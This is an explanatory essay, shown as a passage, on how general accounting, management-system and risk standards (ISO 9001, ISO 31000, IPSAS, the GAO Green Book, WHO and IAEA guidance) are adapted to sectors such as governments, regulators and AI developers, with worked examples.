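# Adapting general accounting, management-system and risk standards to AI developers and regulators

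## What general standards do and how they are adapted

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out, by consensus, rules or guidelines for repeated use. Most standards cover one kind of thing, such as a plug or a concrete beam, but a general standard applies to organisations of any kind, so a bank, a bakery and a ministry can all follow the same text. The best-known general standards cover accounting, internal control, quality management and risk, and were written for ordinary companies. Governments, regulators, hospitals and banks later adopted them, usually with extra text to make them fit, and companies that develop artificial intelligence now do the same.

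AI developers have a particular reason to borrow from general standards. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe that most risk standards written specifically for AI predate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and address narrower systems. They also find that the safety practices now emerging around frontier models often fit badly with established risk management. The older general standards come with decades of practice, people trained to check compliance, and a vocabulary that regulators already know. How well they work for AI depends a good deal on what they were designed to do.

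Many of these standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO often works with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires them.

### Accounting, management and risk

An accounting standard sets out what a financial statement must contain and how a company arrives at the figures. For example, under IAS 2, the international accounting standard on inventories, a furniture shop with tables that cost €100,000 but would now sell for only €60,000 must report the lower figure. Audit standards govern how an auditor checks the shop's accounts, including how to plan the work, when to attend a stock count, how much evidence is enough, and what form the final opinion takes. An audit provides assurance,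 which is an independent practitioner's conclusion, at a stated level of confidence, on whether something meets agreed criteria. A financial auditor offers "reasonable" assurance, which is high but not absolute, that the accounts contain no error large enough to affect a reader's decisions. Related texts, the best known of which is the American COSO framework, cover internal control, the processes by which an organisation gains reasonable assurance that it meets its operating, reporting and compliance objectives.

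A management-system standard deals with how an organisation runs itself. ISO/IEC (2026), in the rules for their committees, define a management system as the interacting elements with which an organisation sets policies and objectives, together with the processes for achieving them. In practice, these are policies, roles, processes and records. The most popular standard of this type is ISO 9001, on quality management systems, which aims to ensure that products or services meet stated requirements. More than one million organisations in 189 countries use it, according to *ISO 9001:2026*, an overview by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). A bakery that supplies hospitals and adopts ISO 9001 has to establish what the hospitals and food laws require of its bread, give named people responsibility for meeting those requirements, train its staff, keep records, and deal with loaves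 that do not meet them. ISO 9001 does not set requirements for the bread itself, such as how much salt it may contain.

Risk standards describe how an organisation finds what could go wrong, judges how much it matters, and deals with it. ISO 31000 applies to any organisation and any kind of risk. A ferry company that follows it might list fires, collisions and a jump in fuel prices, estimate the likelihood and consequences of each, and compare the results with its risk criteria, which it uses to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Narrower standards include ISO 14971, which covers medical devices, and ISO/IEC Guide 51, which helps committees write safety provisions into product standards. In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It groups the outcomes an organisation should aim for under four functions: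 govern (assign responsibility and set policy), map (establish the context and the risks), measure (assess the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them).

Accounting, management-system and risk standards differ in how much is settled before the people using them start work. Accountants have a common unit, money, and a finished statement that is either materially right or materially wrong. A quality manager has requirements that someone else has usually written down. A ferry company's risk manager has to compare the risk of a fire with the risk of a rise in fuel prices, and no standard provides a common measure for the two.

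### The shared structure and the cycle behind it

Since 2012 ISO has given its management-system standards (MSS) a common format, which it calls the harmonized structure. Each standard opens with three clauses on scope, references and terms, followed by seven with fixed numbers and titles: context of the organisation (4), leadership (5), planning (6), support (7), operation (8), performance evaluation (9) and improvement (10). The standards also share much of their wording. ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use* prints the common sentences with the placeholder "XXX", which each committee replaces with its own subject, such as quality, energy, food safety or road safety. Committees may add text on their subject, but ISO/IEC (2021) forbids additions that contradict or undermine the shared text. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, follows the same structure.

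The arrangement makes it easier for a company to use one management system for quality, environment and security. It also means that much of any such standard has little to do with its subject. In the final draft of the newest ISO 9001, *Quality management systems* (2026), the clause on operation, which includes rules on design, purchasing, production and release, takes up about a third of the requirements. Much of the rest could apply to energy or food safety with only modest changes.

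The clauses follow a loop known as plan-do-check-act. Suppose the hospital bakery worries about allergen labels. It plans (clause 6) by setting an objective of no more than one wrong label in 10,000 loaves and finding the people and machines to achieve it. It then bakes and labels as planned (clauses 7 and 8). It checks (clause 9) by counting wrong labels and auditing its own procedures. Finally, it acts on the results (clause 10). If the count is too high, it looks for the cause and changes the process. It then starts the loop again.

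The loop works towards whatever objective the organisation sets. If the bakery had accepted one wrong label in every 100 loaves, and neither the law nor its customers had objected, its records would look just as orderly. This matters a lot where nobody outside the organisation has set the important limits, but little in cases like bread, where food law sets them.

### What a certificate covers

Standards writers mark requirements with "shall" and guidance with "should". ISO/IEC call a management-system standard with requirements "Type A" and one with guidance "Type B". ISO 9001 is Type A, and a companion, ISO 9002, offers guidance on applying it. An auditor can check a company against a requirement and record a failure, while guidance leaves the company free to do something else. ISO 31000 consists entirely of guidance, and ISO did not intend it for certification. A company that says it "aligns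 with ISO 31000" has therefore committed itself to much less than one certified under ISO 9001, although the two claims look similar in marketing material.

Certification is an independent body's written statement that a system, product or service meets a standard. For management systems, certification bodies audit companies, accreditation bodies assess the certification bodies, and Global ACI, an international association of accreditation bodies, sets common rules. When ISO published the new ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026, Global ACI (2026) set a three-year transition period. From 31 March 2028, certification bodies may issue new accredited certificates only for the 2026 edition.

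A management-system certificate concerns the organisation, not what it sells. ISO/IEC forbid committees to put product specifications, test methods or performance limits for products into a management-system standard. *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, a statement by the International Accreditation Forum and ISO on food-safety certificates, explains that a certificate does not mean that the company will never have to recall a product, that anyone has certified its products, or that the certification body has verified full compliance with the law. Outsiders may instead expect the organisation to follow certain working practices. The list published by Accredia, the Italian accreditation body, includes monitoring the characteristics that the organisation has defined for its products, preventing failures, and running effective internal audits and management reviews.

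Product approval differs in that a regulator or laboratory examines the product itself, or evidence about it, against set limits. A medicines regulator licensing a drug checks how the factory works, but also whether the drug helps patients and how it affects the liver. Buyers often blur this distinction, with some reason, since a well-run factory is some evidence of good products. IAF and ISO acknowledge in *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* that public and private buyers often use the certificate to gain confidence in products and services. How much confidence it deserves depends on whether good product requirements exist for the system to meet.

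### Two meanings of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are those of the organisation that applies the standard. Guide 51 and ISO 14971 define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, where harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Missed sales targets and favourable falls in interest rates are therefore covered by the ISO 31000 definition but not by the one in Guide 51 and ISO 14971.

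A risk can be negligible for a company's profit but serious for the people it affects, as a hypothetical case shows. A factory stores solvent beside a river, upstream of a town. Its engineers estimate a one in 1,000 chance each year of a major leak, which would make 2,000 people ill. Insurance pays for all damage above the first €1 million. If the company's objective is profit, the leak represents an expected loss of €1,000 a year, which is negligible for a company that earns €50 million. Insurance does not reduce the expected harm, which averages two people ill per year, with 2,000 falling ill at once if the leak happens.

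The company could make the town's health one of its objectives, and applying ISO 31000 would then produce much the same result as applying Guide 51. But the definition alone does not require this, so the choice is up to the company's management. Ziosi and colleagues prefer Guide 51 for frontier AI because its primary objective is protecting people. They also write "mitigation" instead of the ISO 31000 term "risk treatment", because treatment includes transferring a risk to someone else or simply accepting it, and neither reduces any harm.

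ISO has not settled on one definition of risk. The committee rules in ISO/IEC (2024) allowed a group writing a risk standard to choose whichever definition suited its purpose and stakeholders, whereas a group writing a quality standard for one industry had to adopt the vocabulary of the ISO 9000 family, word for word or by reference. Two documents with "risk management" in their titles may therefore measure losses to different people. Anyone who applies a risk standard in a new field has to check which definition it uses.

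### Four ways to adapt a general standard

The simplest way to use a general standard in a particular sector is to apply its text unchanged. ISO encourages this, and ISO/IEC's view is that a general management-system standard should be broad enough to remove or minimise the need for sector-specific versions. ISO 9001 is also more flexible than its reputation suggests, since companies that adopt it need not follow its clause order in their own documents or use its terms. They must still work out what those terms mean in their own sector. A school that adopts ISO 9001, for example, must decide whether its customer is the pupil, the parent or the education ministry, and two schools that decide differently will build different systems under the same certificate.

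Supplementary guidance deals with that problem by interpreting the requirements rather than changing them. ISO/IEC 27003, for example, explains how to put the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 into practice. Guidance takes little work to write and is easy to revise, but interpretation can change what a requirement means even when its wording stays the same, and ISO has been wary of that. The 2024 ISO/IEC rules barred sector versions from interpreting, changing or subtracting from the general requirements, and sent questions of interpretation back to the general standard's own committee. The 2026 edition says that sector versions may not alter, duplicate or contradict the requirements. In information security, however, ISO/IEC 27009 gave rules for how sector versions could "add to, refine or interpret" ISO/IEC 27001, according to ISO27001security's *Information security policies*.

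A profile selects the items of a general framework that matter for one sector, technology or use, and elaborates them. Under ISO/IEC committee rules, a profile identifies the standards, and the options within them, that together meet the needs of a domain. NIST's AI framework provides for "use-case profiles" in fields such as finance and healthcare. Its profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, lists twelve risks, including confidently stated falsehoods and help with chemical or biological weapons, and adds suggested actions to the framework's existing items without changing the framework itself. Because the framework is voluntary, so is the profile, and an organisation may adopt only some of the suggested actions.

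Where guidance is too weak, a sector can add its own requirements. The nuclear industry did so with ISO 19443, which sets requirements for applying ISO 9001 in the nuclear supply chain. A supplier has to meet all of ISO 9001 and the nuclear additions. Under the 2024 rules, such a standard had to refer to the whole of ISO 9001 or reproduce its clauses verbatim, and any borrowed text had to be marked. This keeps the original meaning intact, and a buyer outside the industry can still tell what the certificate means. The drawback is that the sector standard depends on when ISO revises ISO 9001. ISO (2026) lists a revised draft of ISO 19443 that was in circulation in March, with a title that still referred to the 2015 edition of ISO 9001. ISO replaced that edition six months later.

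None of these three routes allows a sector to drop a requirement that does not suit it. To do that, the sector has to write a new standard modelled on the old one, as the medical-device industry did with ISO 13485. ISO 13485 keeps ISO 9001's core requirements for controlled documents, management review, internal audit, supplier control and corrective action. It replaces the aims of customer satisfaction and continual improvement, which are hard for a regulator to enforce, with those of keeping the system effective and making devices that meet regulatory requirements. It also adds requirements specific to medical devices, such as tracing individual implants, controlling sterile production and reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

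ISO 9001 and ISO 13485, the medical-device standard, have since developed separately. Trevino (2026), in *The Standard You Stopped Reading In 1996 Just Rewrote Your 2030 Audit*, a column for the device industry, writes that the medical-device committee regularly waits one cycle after the ISO 9001 committee introduces a concept, tests whether regulators can accept it, and then adopts a narrower version. In 2016 the device committee declined the shared clause structure. Trevino credits that refusal with making regulators comfortable enough to write ISO 13485 into law. This is one industry expert's interpretation of their motives, though a stable standard is certainly easier to write into law. The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since incorporated the 2016 text into its own regulation.

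If the committee revises ISO 13485, the FDA must either go through formal rulemaking, which takes years, or keep enforcing the 2016 text while other countries move to the new one. The new ISO 9001 already has material that ISO 13485 lacks, including requirements on quality culture and ethical behaviour and a firmer procedure for checking whether a change to the system worked. A sector that writes its own standard gains control over the content, but it may lose some of that control once a government depends on the text.

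### Questions to put to any transfer

These routes differ in how much of the text they change. Whichever route is chosen, five questions help to judge whether the transfer works.

- What object does the standard judge? It may be a set of accounts, an organisation or a product. A regulator who wants to know whether an AI model is dangerous learns about it only indirectly from a certificate for the developer's management system.
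- Whose loss counts? For the solvent factory, the answer changed the risk from a trifle to a possible disaster. A standard written to protect shareholders or customers may have no place for people who never dealt with the company.
- What can anyone measure? The furniture shop can look up a price, and a device maker can count failures among thousands of pacemakers. For a harm that has never happened there is no such count. A requirement to keep the risk below a limit can then shrink into a requirement to keep records about it.
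- Who checks? The organisation may check itself, a customer may do it, or an independent body may, and ISO/IEC allow for all three. An independent checker needs the skill to recognise a failure, access to the evidence, and enough distance from the client who pays the fee.
- What follows from failure? A company that fails an ISO 9001 audit has to correct the fault or lose its certificate, which costs it something only if customers or regulators insist on one. A device maker that breaches ISO 13485 in the United States now breaks federal regulation, and the FDA can act against its products.

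## Business accounting and control rules rewritten for government

Governments keep accounts and guard against fraud much as companies do, but most of their work earns no money. Two bodies have spent decades adapting business rules to that difference. The International Public Sector Accounting Standards Board (IPSASB) writes accounting standards for national, regional and local governments. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, writes the internal control standards for those agencies. Each wrote a new standard based on a business text, as the medical-device industry did with ISO 13485.

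### From company accounts to government accounts

Companies in many countries prepare their accounts under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes. The International Public Sector Accounting Standards Board (IPSASB) adapts these into International Public Sector Accounting Standards (IPSAS). Both sets use accrual accounting, which records what an organisation owns and owes as well as the cash it receives and pays.

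Some rules need only a small change. Under the business inventory rule, the furniture shop writes its unsold tables down to their selling price. A health ministry that buys €100,000 of vaccines to give away will receive nothing for them, so under the same rule it would have to write them down to zero on the day they arrived. The public-sector version, IPSAS 12, instead uses the price the ministry would have to pay to replace them. If that price has fallen to €80,000, the ministry reports the vaccines at €80,000.

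IPSASB's *Process for Reviewing and Adapting IASB Documents* (2008), which the board re-edited in 2023, sets out four steps for deciding on such changes. The board first asks whether anything about the public sector justifies departing from the business text. It may depart if the text would defeat the purposes of public-sector reporting, make the information less useful, or cost too much to apply. Relevant circumstances can include sovereign powers, donated assets, social benefits and assets that generate no cash. The board also considers whether a departure would fit its other standards and the rules for government statistics. If it finds no reason to depart, it goes straight to the last step, which changes only style and vocabulary, such as replacing "business" with "entity" or "operation".

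If there is a reason, the second step is to decide whether the matter needs a separate project. It probably does when the business standards do not cover it at all. The board's example is the service concession, in which a company builds and runs something like a toll road on a government's behalf. The IASB's guidance covered the company's accounting but not the government's, so the road could have ended up in neither set of accounts. IPSASB started its own project to fill the gap. Where the business standards cover an issue but treat it badly for governments, the board weighs how common and important the issue is in the public sector.

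If an adaptation is enough, the board's third step is to make only the changes needed to address the problem that prompted it. The board may alter how governments measure an item, remove an option that makes no sense for them, or add public-sector examples. It publishes its reasons with each standard, so readers can see what it changed and why.

Taxes, grants and other transfers needed separate rules. A shop earns revenue by handing over goods, but a taxpayer gets nothing specific in return for a tax payment, so the usual test for when revenue is earned does not work. Under IPSASB's revenue standard, IPSAS 47, a government records tax revenue when the taxed event occurs. If a worker earns taxable income in December and pays the tax in April, the government records the revenue in December, usually as an estimate. If a town receives a grant on the enforceable condition that it build a clinic,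 it records the revenue as it meets that condition. IPSAS 48 covers the accounting of the government that gives the grant.

Business standards keep changing, so a sector that adapts one only once will soon have an outdated version. In January, IPSASB (2025) announced the results of a review of seven official interpretations of business standards. The board left out one on the cost of disposing of electronic waste because it would rarely apply to public bodies, and postponed a decision on one about levies until the IASB finishes related work (IPSASB, 2025). FM magazine's *IPSASB proposes narrow-scope amendments to reflect updated guidance* reports that more amendments are coming. The board approved 12 final pronouncements in 2023 and 2024, according to IPSASB's *Building for the Future* (2025).

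### A school that loses its pupils

Accountants call an asset impaired when its book value is more than it is worth. Under IAS 36, the business standard, they compare the book value with either what the asset would sell for, less selling costs, or its "value in use", whichever is higher. Value in use is the present value of the cash the asset will bring in.

Suppose a private school has a building with a book value of 1.25 million, and most of its pupils leave. The owners expect the remaining pupils to bring in 60,000 a year after costs for the 20 years the building will last. At a discount rate of 8%, that income is worth about 589,000 today. If the building would sell for less than that, the school has to report a loss of about 661,000.

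A free public school brings in no cash, so its value in use under the business test would be zero whether it had 1,000 pupils or none. The building would be written off completely unless it could be sold for a good price. IPSASB therefore issued a separate standard in 2004, IPSAS 21, for assets that do not generate cash. Its test is based on the asset's remaining service potential, which is the asset's capacity to provide services that further the organisation's objectives.

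Public bodies still apply a version of the business test to assets they run for a commercial return. IPSASB's *IPSAS 21, Impairment of Non-Cash-Generating Assets* (2025) gives the example of a public hospital in which nine of the ten wards treat fee-paying patients on a commercial basis. When an asset's purpose is unclear, public bodies presume that they do not hold it for profit.

For two decades, IPSAS 21 included a worked example about a school district that built a three-storey school in 1983 for 2.5 million currency units and expected it to last 40 years. In 2003, enrolment fell from 1,000 to 200 after a major local employer went bankrupt and families moved away. The district closed the top two floors and did not expect to reopen them.

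The building was halfway through its life, so its book value was 1.25 million. A new one-storey school, big enough for the remaining pupils, would have cost 1.3 million. The district halved that figure to account for the existing building's age, which put its remaining service potential at 650,000. The impairment loss was the difference between this and the book value, or 600,000. The district would report the loss in that year's accounts, and its annual depreciation would fall from 62,500 to 32,500.

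A temporary dip in enrolment would not have had this effect, because the standard requires significant, long-term changes. An idle asset is not necessarily impaired either. A fire engine that waits in the station for most of the year provides standby capacity, which the 2004 text treats as part of the service.

IPSASB's *Amendments to IPSAS Standards as a Result of the Application of IPSAS* (2025) later replaced "value in use" in the IPSAS 21 test with "current operational value", the amount an organisation would pay now, in the least costly manner, for the asset's remaining service potential. The test still uses the higher of this amount and the sale price. Governments must apply the change to accounting periods that begin on or after 1 January 2028, and may apply it earlier.

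The board made the change largely because of terminology. IPSAS 21 had kept the business term "value in use" and defined it as the "present value" of remaining service potential. Present value suggests discounted estimates of future cash flows, which IAS 36 requires, but none of the three methods in IPSAS 21 involved discounting. "Value in use" therefore had different meanings in two closely related standards. Some commenters on the draft warned that the new measure would be hard to estimate in their countries, or wanted a full review of IPSAS 21 first. The board went ahead, partly because the old and new measures have so much in common.

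The 2025 text omits the example of the half-empty school, but the result for that school would probably be similar, since current operational value also reflects a building's age and usefulness. The closest new example is a council's home for 100 children, which new regulations limit to 50. The home's book value is 1.8 million, and a building of similar age for 50 children would cost 1.2 million, including adaptations, so the council reports a loss of 600,000. The home loses only a third of its value, despite losing half of its places, because the test measures the cost of providing the remaining places, and in this example a smaller home costs more per child.

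The sale price can also hide a fall in service. In another of the new examples, a school district has an office building with a book value of 500,000. Demand for the support services housed there has dropped, and they would now fit in about 30% of the space. But the building would sell for 2 million, so the district reports no loss. This is reasonable for a reader who wants to know whether public money is safe, but less helpful for one who wants to know how well the district serves its schools.

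The valuation also depends heavily on judgement. In one example, a ship hits a pillar of a bridge with a book value of 10 million, and three of the four lanes are closed. The city estimates the remaining value at 5 million, but the example gives no calculation for this figure. Service potential is still a big improvement on a cash test, which would value most public assets at nothing. However, it measures capacity and cost, and gives little indication of whether the pupils in the school learn anything.

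### The power to tax

Critics object that such fixes are not enough, because business accounting wrongly treats a government like a company. A company has to win customers and can close down if it fails, whereas a government can raise taxes and has to keep running schools and courts whether or not they pay for themselves.

A state with assets of 500 billion and debts of 800 billion may be sound if it collects 300 billion in taxes every year and its citizens could afford to pay more, although a company with those figures would probably be heading for bankruptcy. Under IPSAS, the power to collect future taxes does not appear on the balance sheet as an asset, and most of the state pensions that the government will have to pay in coming decades do not appear as liabilities. Both omissions follow from sensible rules about what an organisation already controls or owes, but they mean that the balance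 sheet leaves out much of what determines whether a state can meet its obligations.

The standard-setters reply that they no longer rely on business concepts alone. In a staff question-and-answer paper, IPSASB (2023) describes how it developed a conceptual framework specifically for the public sector. Between 2008 and 2013 it issued four consultation papers, four drafts and a separate draft on the sector's key characteristics. The board has also added rules for assets that companies seldom own. IPSAS 45, which it issued along with its new measurement standard, includes guidance on heritage and infrastructure (IPSASB, 2023). IPSASB also offers a guideline on projecting the state's long-term revenue and spending.

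This is a good answer to the charge that IPSASB ignores what makes governments different, but a weaker one to the complaint about the starting point, because the board still starts by asking whether to depart from the business text. Anyone who wants a different rule therefore has to justify it. This seems to work well for buildings and vaccines, and it saves the board from reinventing rules that already fit. It seems to work less well for judging whether a state can afford its promises, because that depends mainly on forecasts, and IPSASB's guideline on forecasts is voluntary.

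### From COSO to the Green Book

An organisation's accounts show what it owns and owes, while internal control is meant to keep it working towards its objectives during the year. The COSO internal control framework for companies has five components and 17 principles. It is named after its publisher, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a group of American accounting and auditing associations.

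The version for federal agencies, GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), is known as the Green Book and keeps both numbers and the general purpose. An agency that pays grants to flood victims can illustrate the five components:

- **Control environment:** The head of the agency makes clear that nobody may speed up a friend's claim, and holds staff to it.
- **Risk assessment:** Staff work out how false or mistaken claims could get through.
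- **Control activities:** They check each address against property records before they pay.
- **Information and communication:** They make sure that the records are reliable and that warnings reach the people who approve claims.
- **Monitoring:** They test a sample of payments and correct whatever went wrong.

All five components have to work, and work together. If one principle fails, GAO considers both its component and the whole system ineffective. An agency can only rarely decide that a principle is irrelevant, and has to document why when it does.

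The bigger changes concern who oversees management. COSO expects a company to have a board of directors independent of management, with the power to dismiss the chief executive. Most federal agencies have no such board, so the Green Book refers to an "oversight body", which may consist of one or a few senior managers. The Green Book does not count them as management while they act in this role, although they are partly overseeing themselves. It asks whoever chooses the members to consider the "possible independence" they need, a much weaker demand than COSO's.

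Outside scrutiny makes up for some of this. An agency may have an inspector general, who investigates it from a separate office, and GAO audits it for Congress. The Green Book does not count either as part of the agency's internal control, so management cannot leave internal control to its auditors.

In government, several groups take the place of shareholders. The Green Book lists the White House, Congress, the Office of Management and Budget and the Treasury as possible key stakeholders, and it calls for an agency's ethical standards to balance the concerns of regulators, employees and the public, among others. Shareholders mostly agree that they want the company to be worth more, but Congress and the White House may want opposite things from the same agency, and no internal control framework can settle that disagreement.

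The agency's mission takes the place of profit. Laws often fix an agency's objectives, structure and even methods, so compliance matters more than in most companies. GAO does not intend the Green Book to limit or interfere with authorised lawmaking, rulemaking or other discretionary policy decisions. An auditor can therefore use it to ask whether the flood agency paid the people who qualified, but not whether Congress should have offered the grants. However, GAO lists "unsuitable objectives" among the things that can defeat an internal control system.

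Unlike COSO's framework, the Green Book has legal force. The Federal Managers' Financial Integrity Act of 1982 requires executive agencies to follow it, while state governments and non-profit organisations may choose to adopt it. Each year the head of an agency must state whether its controls comply with the Act. If they do not, the agency must report the material weaknesses, with a plan and schedule for correcting them. Reporting weaknesses exposes the agency to criticism and pressure from Congress, but not to bankruptcy or the loss of a licence.

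The 2025 revision replaced the 2014 edition and took effect with fiscal year 2026. Agencies must now consider improper payments and information security, as well as fraud, when they assess risks. A payment can be improper without being fraudulent, for example when a clerk pays an honest applicant twice. Agencies must also write down the results of their risk assessments and have a documented process for dealing with major changes, such as a new emergency programme.

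The revision also tells managers to put prevention first where appropriate. GAO criticises the "pay and chase" approach, in which an agency pays first and tries to recover mistaken payments later. Suppose the flood agency pays 10,000 grants of $5,000 each, and 4% of them go to people who do not qualify. That is $2 million in mistaken payments. If the agency spends $300,000 to recover half of the money, it still loses $1.3 million. Checking every claim beforehand at $20 each would cost $200,000, which would be worthwhile even if the checks caught only a fifth of the mistakes. This calculation leaves out the delay that checks would cause for people whose homes are flooded. GAO lets managers weigh that delay against the savings, but it does not accept cost alone as a reason to go without controls.

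### Auditing agencies' use of AI

GAO applied the same approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an accountability framework for federal agencies and other organisations. To develop it, GAO held a forum with experts from government, industry and non-profit organisations. The framework has four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each principle comes with key practices. According to GAO's summary of the framework, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), every practice has a set of questions for agencies, auditors and outside assessors. An agency can therefore see in advance what an auditor is likely to ask.

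GAO has suggested that the Department of Veterans Affairs could draw on these practices when it uses AI. Suppose the department used a model to decide which disability claims need urgent attention. An auditor reviewing governance would ask who is responsible for the model and who can switch it off. For data, the auditor would check whether the past claims used to build the model represent today's veterans, including women and those who served in recent wars. For performance, the auditor would check whether the results are consistent with the programme's objectives, including whether urgent claims move faster. Monitoring would mean repeating these checks after events such as a change in the rules on who qualifies.

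Governance and monitoring have close counterparts in the Green Book. The other two principles require the auditor to examine the system itself more closely. An auditor can check a payment rule in ordinary software by reading it, because the software follows the rule as written. But a model trained on past claims may treat two similar veterans differently for reasons nobody wrote down, so the auditor needs to examine the data and test the results. This requires the right skills. In Senate testimony, Ariga (2023), GAO's chief data scientist, called robust and independent audits important for responsible AI and warned that a lack of skills would make AI systems hard to manage responsibly.

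The framework also inherits the Green Book's reliance on objectives that somebody else has set. If the department's only objective is speed, a model that rejects difficult claims quickly could look successful. This is manageable for a benefits programme because the law describes who is entitled to what, and an auditor can check the model's decisions against it. A general-purpose chatbot would be harder to audit because staff use it for hundreds of different tasks, few of which have a written objective. The framework predates the widespread use of such chatbots, and GAO has since acknowledged that federal oversight needs to evolve as agencies use more generative AI.

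Many agencies will buy their AI models rather than build them. Under the Green Book, management remains responsible for the controls over any work it contracts out and has to understand the contractor's own controls. This rule was written with services such as payroll and claims processing in mind. An agency can ask a payroll firm for an independent report on its procedures and check a sample of payslips. It can also test an AI company's model on its own cases, but it may have no access to the training data and little idea of what the next update will change. It then has to rely on the developer's own controls, and the Green Book does not bind the developer.

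## Quality-management standards applied to regulators

Under ISO 9001, an organisation must meet its customers' requirements and increase their satisfaction, so anyone who applies the standard to a regulator has to decide who the customers are and what it means to serve them well. This is difficult because a regulator's main output is its judgements about others. A medicines regulator, for example, licenses drugs, inspects factories and rejects some applications, and a rejected applicant will probably be unhappy however careful the regulator was.

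### The WHO guideline for medicines regulators

The World Health Organization (WHO) wrote its *Guideline on the implementation of quality management systems for national regulatory authorities* (2020) because earlier guidance on quality management did not focus on regulators, according to *WHO Consults on QMS Guideline for Regulators* (Mezher, 2019). The guideline keeps most of ISO 9001, including the plan-do-check-act cycle, controlled documents and corrective action. It calls for internal audits and management reviews at least once a year. It also ties a regulator's quality-management system to its country's laws and to WHO's separate guidance on reviewing applications, inspecting factories and running laboratories. Regulators may ignore the guideline or use another standard, and WHO does not certify anyone against it.

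The biggest change is to the meaning of "customer", which WHO extends to everyone who uses or relies on the regulator's work, such as the general public, patients, doctors, manufacturers and the health ministry. Their satisfaction depends on both good service and assurance that medicines are safe and effective.

WHO also adapts the word "product" to mean tangible things that the regulator issues, such as guidelines, safety alerts and databases. The medicine itself is the manufacturer's product. A "service" is work that involves dealing with a customer, such as evaluating an application, inspecting a factory or testing a sample. The law largely sets the requirements for these services, so a drug company cannot order a less demanding review. If a request does not match the regulator's requirements, the regulator should tell the company and resolve the difference before starting work.

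By these definitions, a regulator provides the same service whether it approves or refuses an application. The service meets its requirements if the evaluators applied the law and the science correctly, whatever the applicant thinks of the result. A dissatisfied company can use the complaints and appeals procedures that WHO wants every regulator to publish.

A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. Suppose a regulator's laboratory discovers in June that one of its balances has been inaccurate since March. The laboratory should work out which of its results since March are still valid. If a batch of vaccine passed only because of a wrong reading, the regulator should act to prevent harm, for example by recalling the batch, then find the cause and check whether other units have the same problem.

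This works better for wrong approvals than for wrong refusals. A dangerous medicine on the market may injure people, and doctors may report the injuries. A good medicine that the regulator refused never reaches patients, so there are no such reports to investigate. The applicant may appeal, but a small company might give up.

"Design" refers to designing the regulator's own work. If a new law gives a regulator the job of overseeing clinical trials, the regulator's staff should plan the oversight process, consider what could go wrong, compare the process with a similar one that already works, and test it under realistic conditions. The finished design consists of procedures and manuals.

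In business, the clause on customers' property might protect a car that a customer has left at a garage. For a medicines regulator, it covers companies' confidential files and even drugs that inspectors have seized from them.

### Two regulators with the same clauses

WHO's definition of a customer lists people whose interests can conflict, but it does not rank them. In a hypothetical case, two regulators each receive 100 applications a year for new medicines, ten of which have a serious safety problem. An ordinary review takes about 170 days and catches six of the ten. An extra 60-day check on the 20 most doubtful of the remaining applications would catch three of the other four.

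Regulator A treats the applicants as its customers. Under the clause on quality objectives, it promises to decide 90% of applications within 180 days. It surveys the companies to measure their satisfaction and reports how often it met the deadline. If A skips the extra check, it decides every application on time but approves four dangerous medicines. Adding the check makes 20 decisions late, so A misses its target. Its managers then have to find the cause of the delays, and the obvious corrective action is to drop the check.

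Regulator B treats the public as its customer. Its objective is to approve no more than one medicine a year that has a serious problem a good review could have found. It asks patients and doctors for feedback and analyses reports of injuries. B counts the four dangerous approvals as the failure and the extra check as the corrective action.

Both regulators could show an auditor orderly records for every clause. A's approach is too narrow for WHO's definition of customers, which includes patients and the public, but a regulator could easily drift towards it. WHO wants objectives to be measurable where possible, suggests publishing delivery times, and allows regulators to seek feedback from a selected group of customers. Companies are easy to survey and know exactly how long they waited, but patients don't know when a careful review has spared them liver failure.

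B's objective is also flawed, since a regulator could meet it perfectly by refusing every application. The extra check also delays at least 16 sound medicines by two months, and some patients may die while they wait. A regulator that wants to serve the public has to count both kinds of harm, and the harm from delay is harder to trace.

### Nuclear regulators

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives nuclear regulators a clearer order of priorities. It wrote its own management-system requirements instead of a version of ISO 9001. These requirements, *GSR Part 2 Leadership and Management for Safety*, apply both to regulators and to the organisations that run nuclear facilities. The agency's board adopted them in June 2016 as a revision of a 2006 standard, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights senior management's role in maintaining safety* (2016). IAEA's *Organization,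 Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (2018) gives regulators more detailed advice.

An ISO 9001 auditor would recognise much of this material, including documented processes, internal audits, corrective action and the plan-do-check-act cycle. But the IAEA refers to "interested parties" where ISO 9001 refers to customers, and these include people who live near a plant, neighbouring countries, the news media and the nuclear industry. The regulator should find out what they expect and periodically check whether they are satisfied. However, senior managers should give the highest priority to protecting people and the environment from radiation. A nuclear version of Regulator A would therefore struggle to justify dropping a useful safety check on the grounds that applicants disliked it.

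The IAEA also adds that a regulator's management system should protect staff from undue influence, especially from licence holders. The regulator's budget may include fees, but it should not depend on fines or need approval from the part of government that promotes nuclear power. ISO 9001 has little reason to deal with this, since an ordinary business is usually right to do what its customers want.

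The IAEA also addresses the quality of decisions more directly. It advises that the processes that matter most for safety should have more than one safeguard, and that independent review of important decisions may be appropriate. Outside assessors can examine whether regulation effectively keeps facilities safe, as well as whether staff followed their procedures.

Governments and regulators still have to decide how much safety is enough. The IAEA also wants them to control radiation risks without unduly limiting the use of nuclear energy, so they have to weigh safety against that use. Its standards bind the agency and states receiving its assistance, while other states choose whether to adopt them. Regulators can combine them with a general standard. In a draft guide, IAEA (2025) notes that organisations may use international or national standards to help develop their management systems.

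### Local governments and elections

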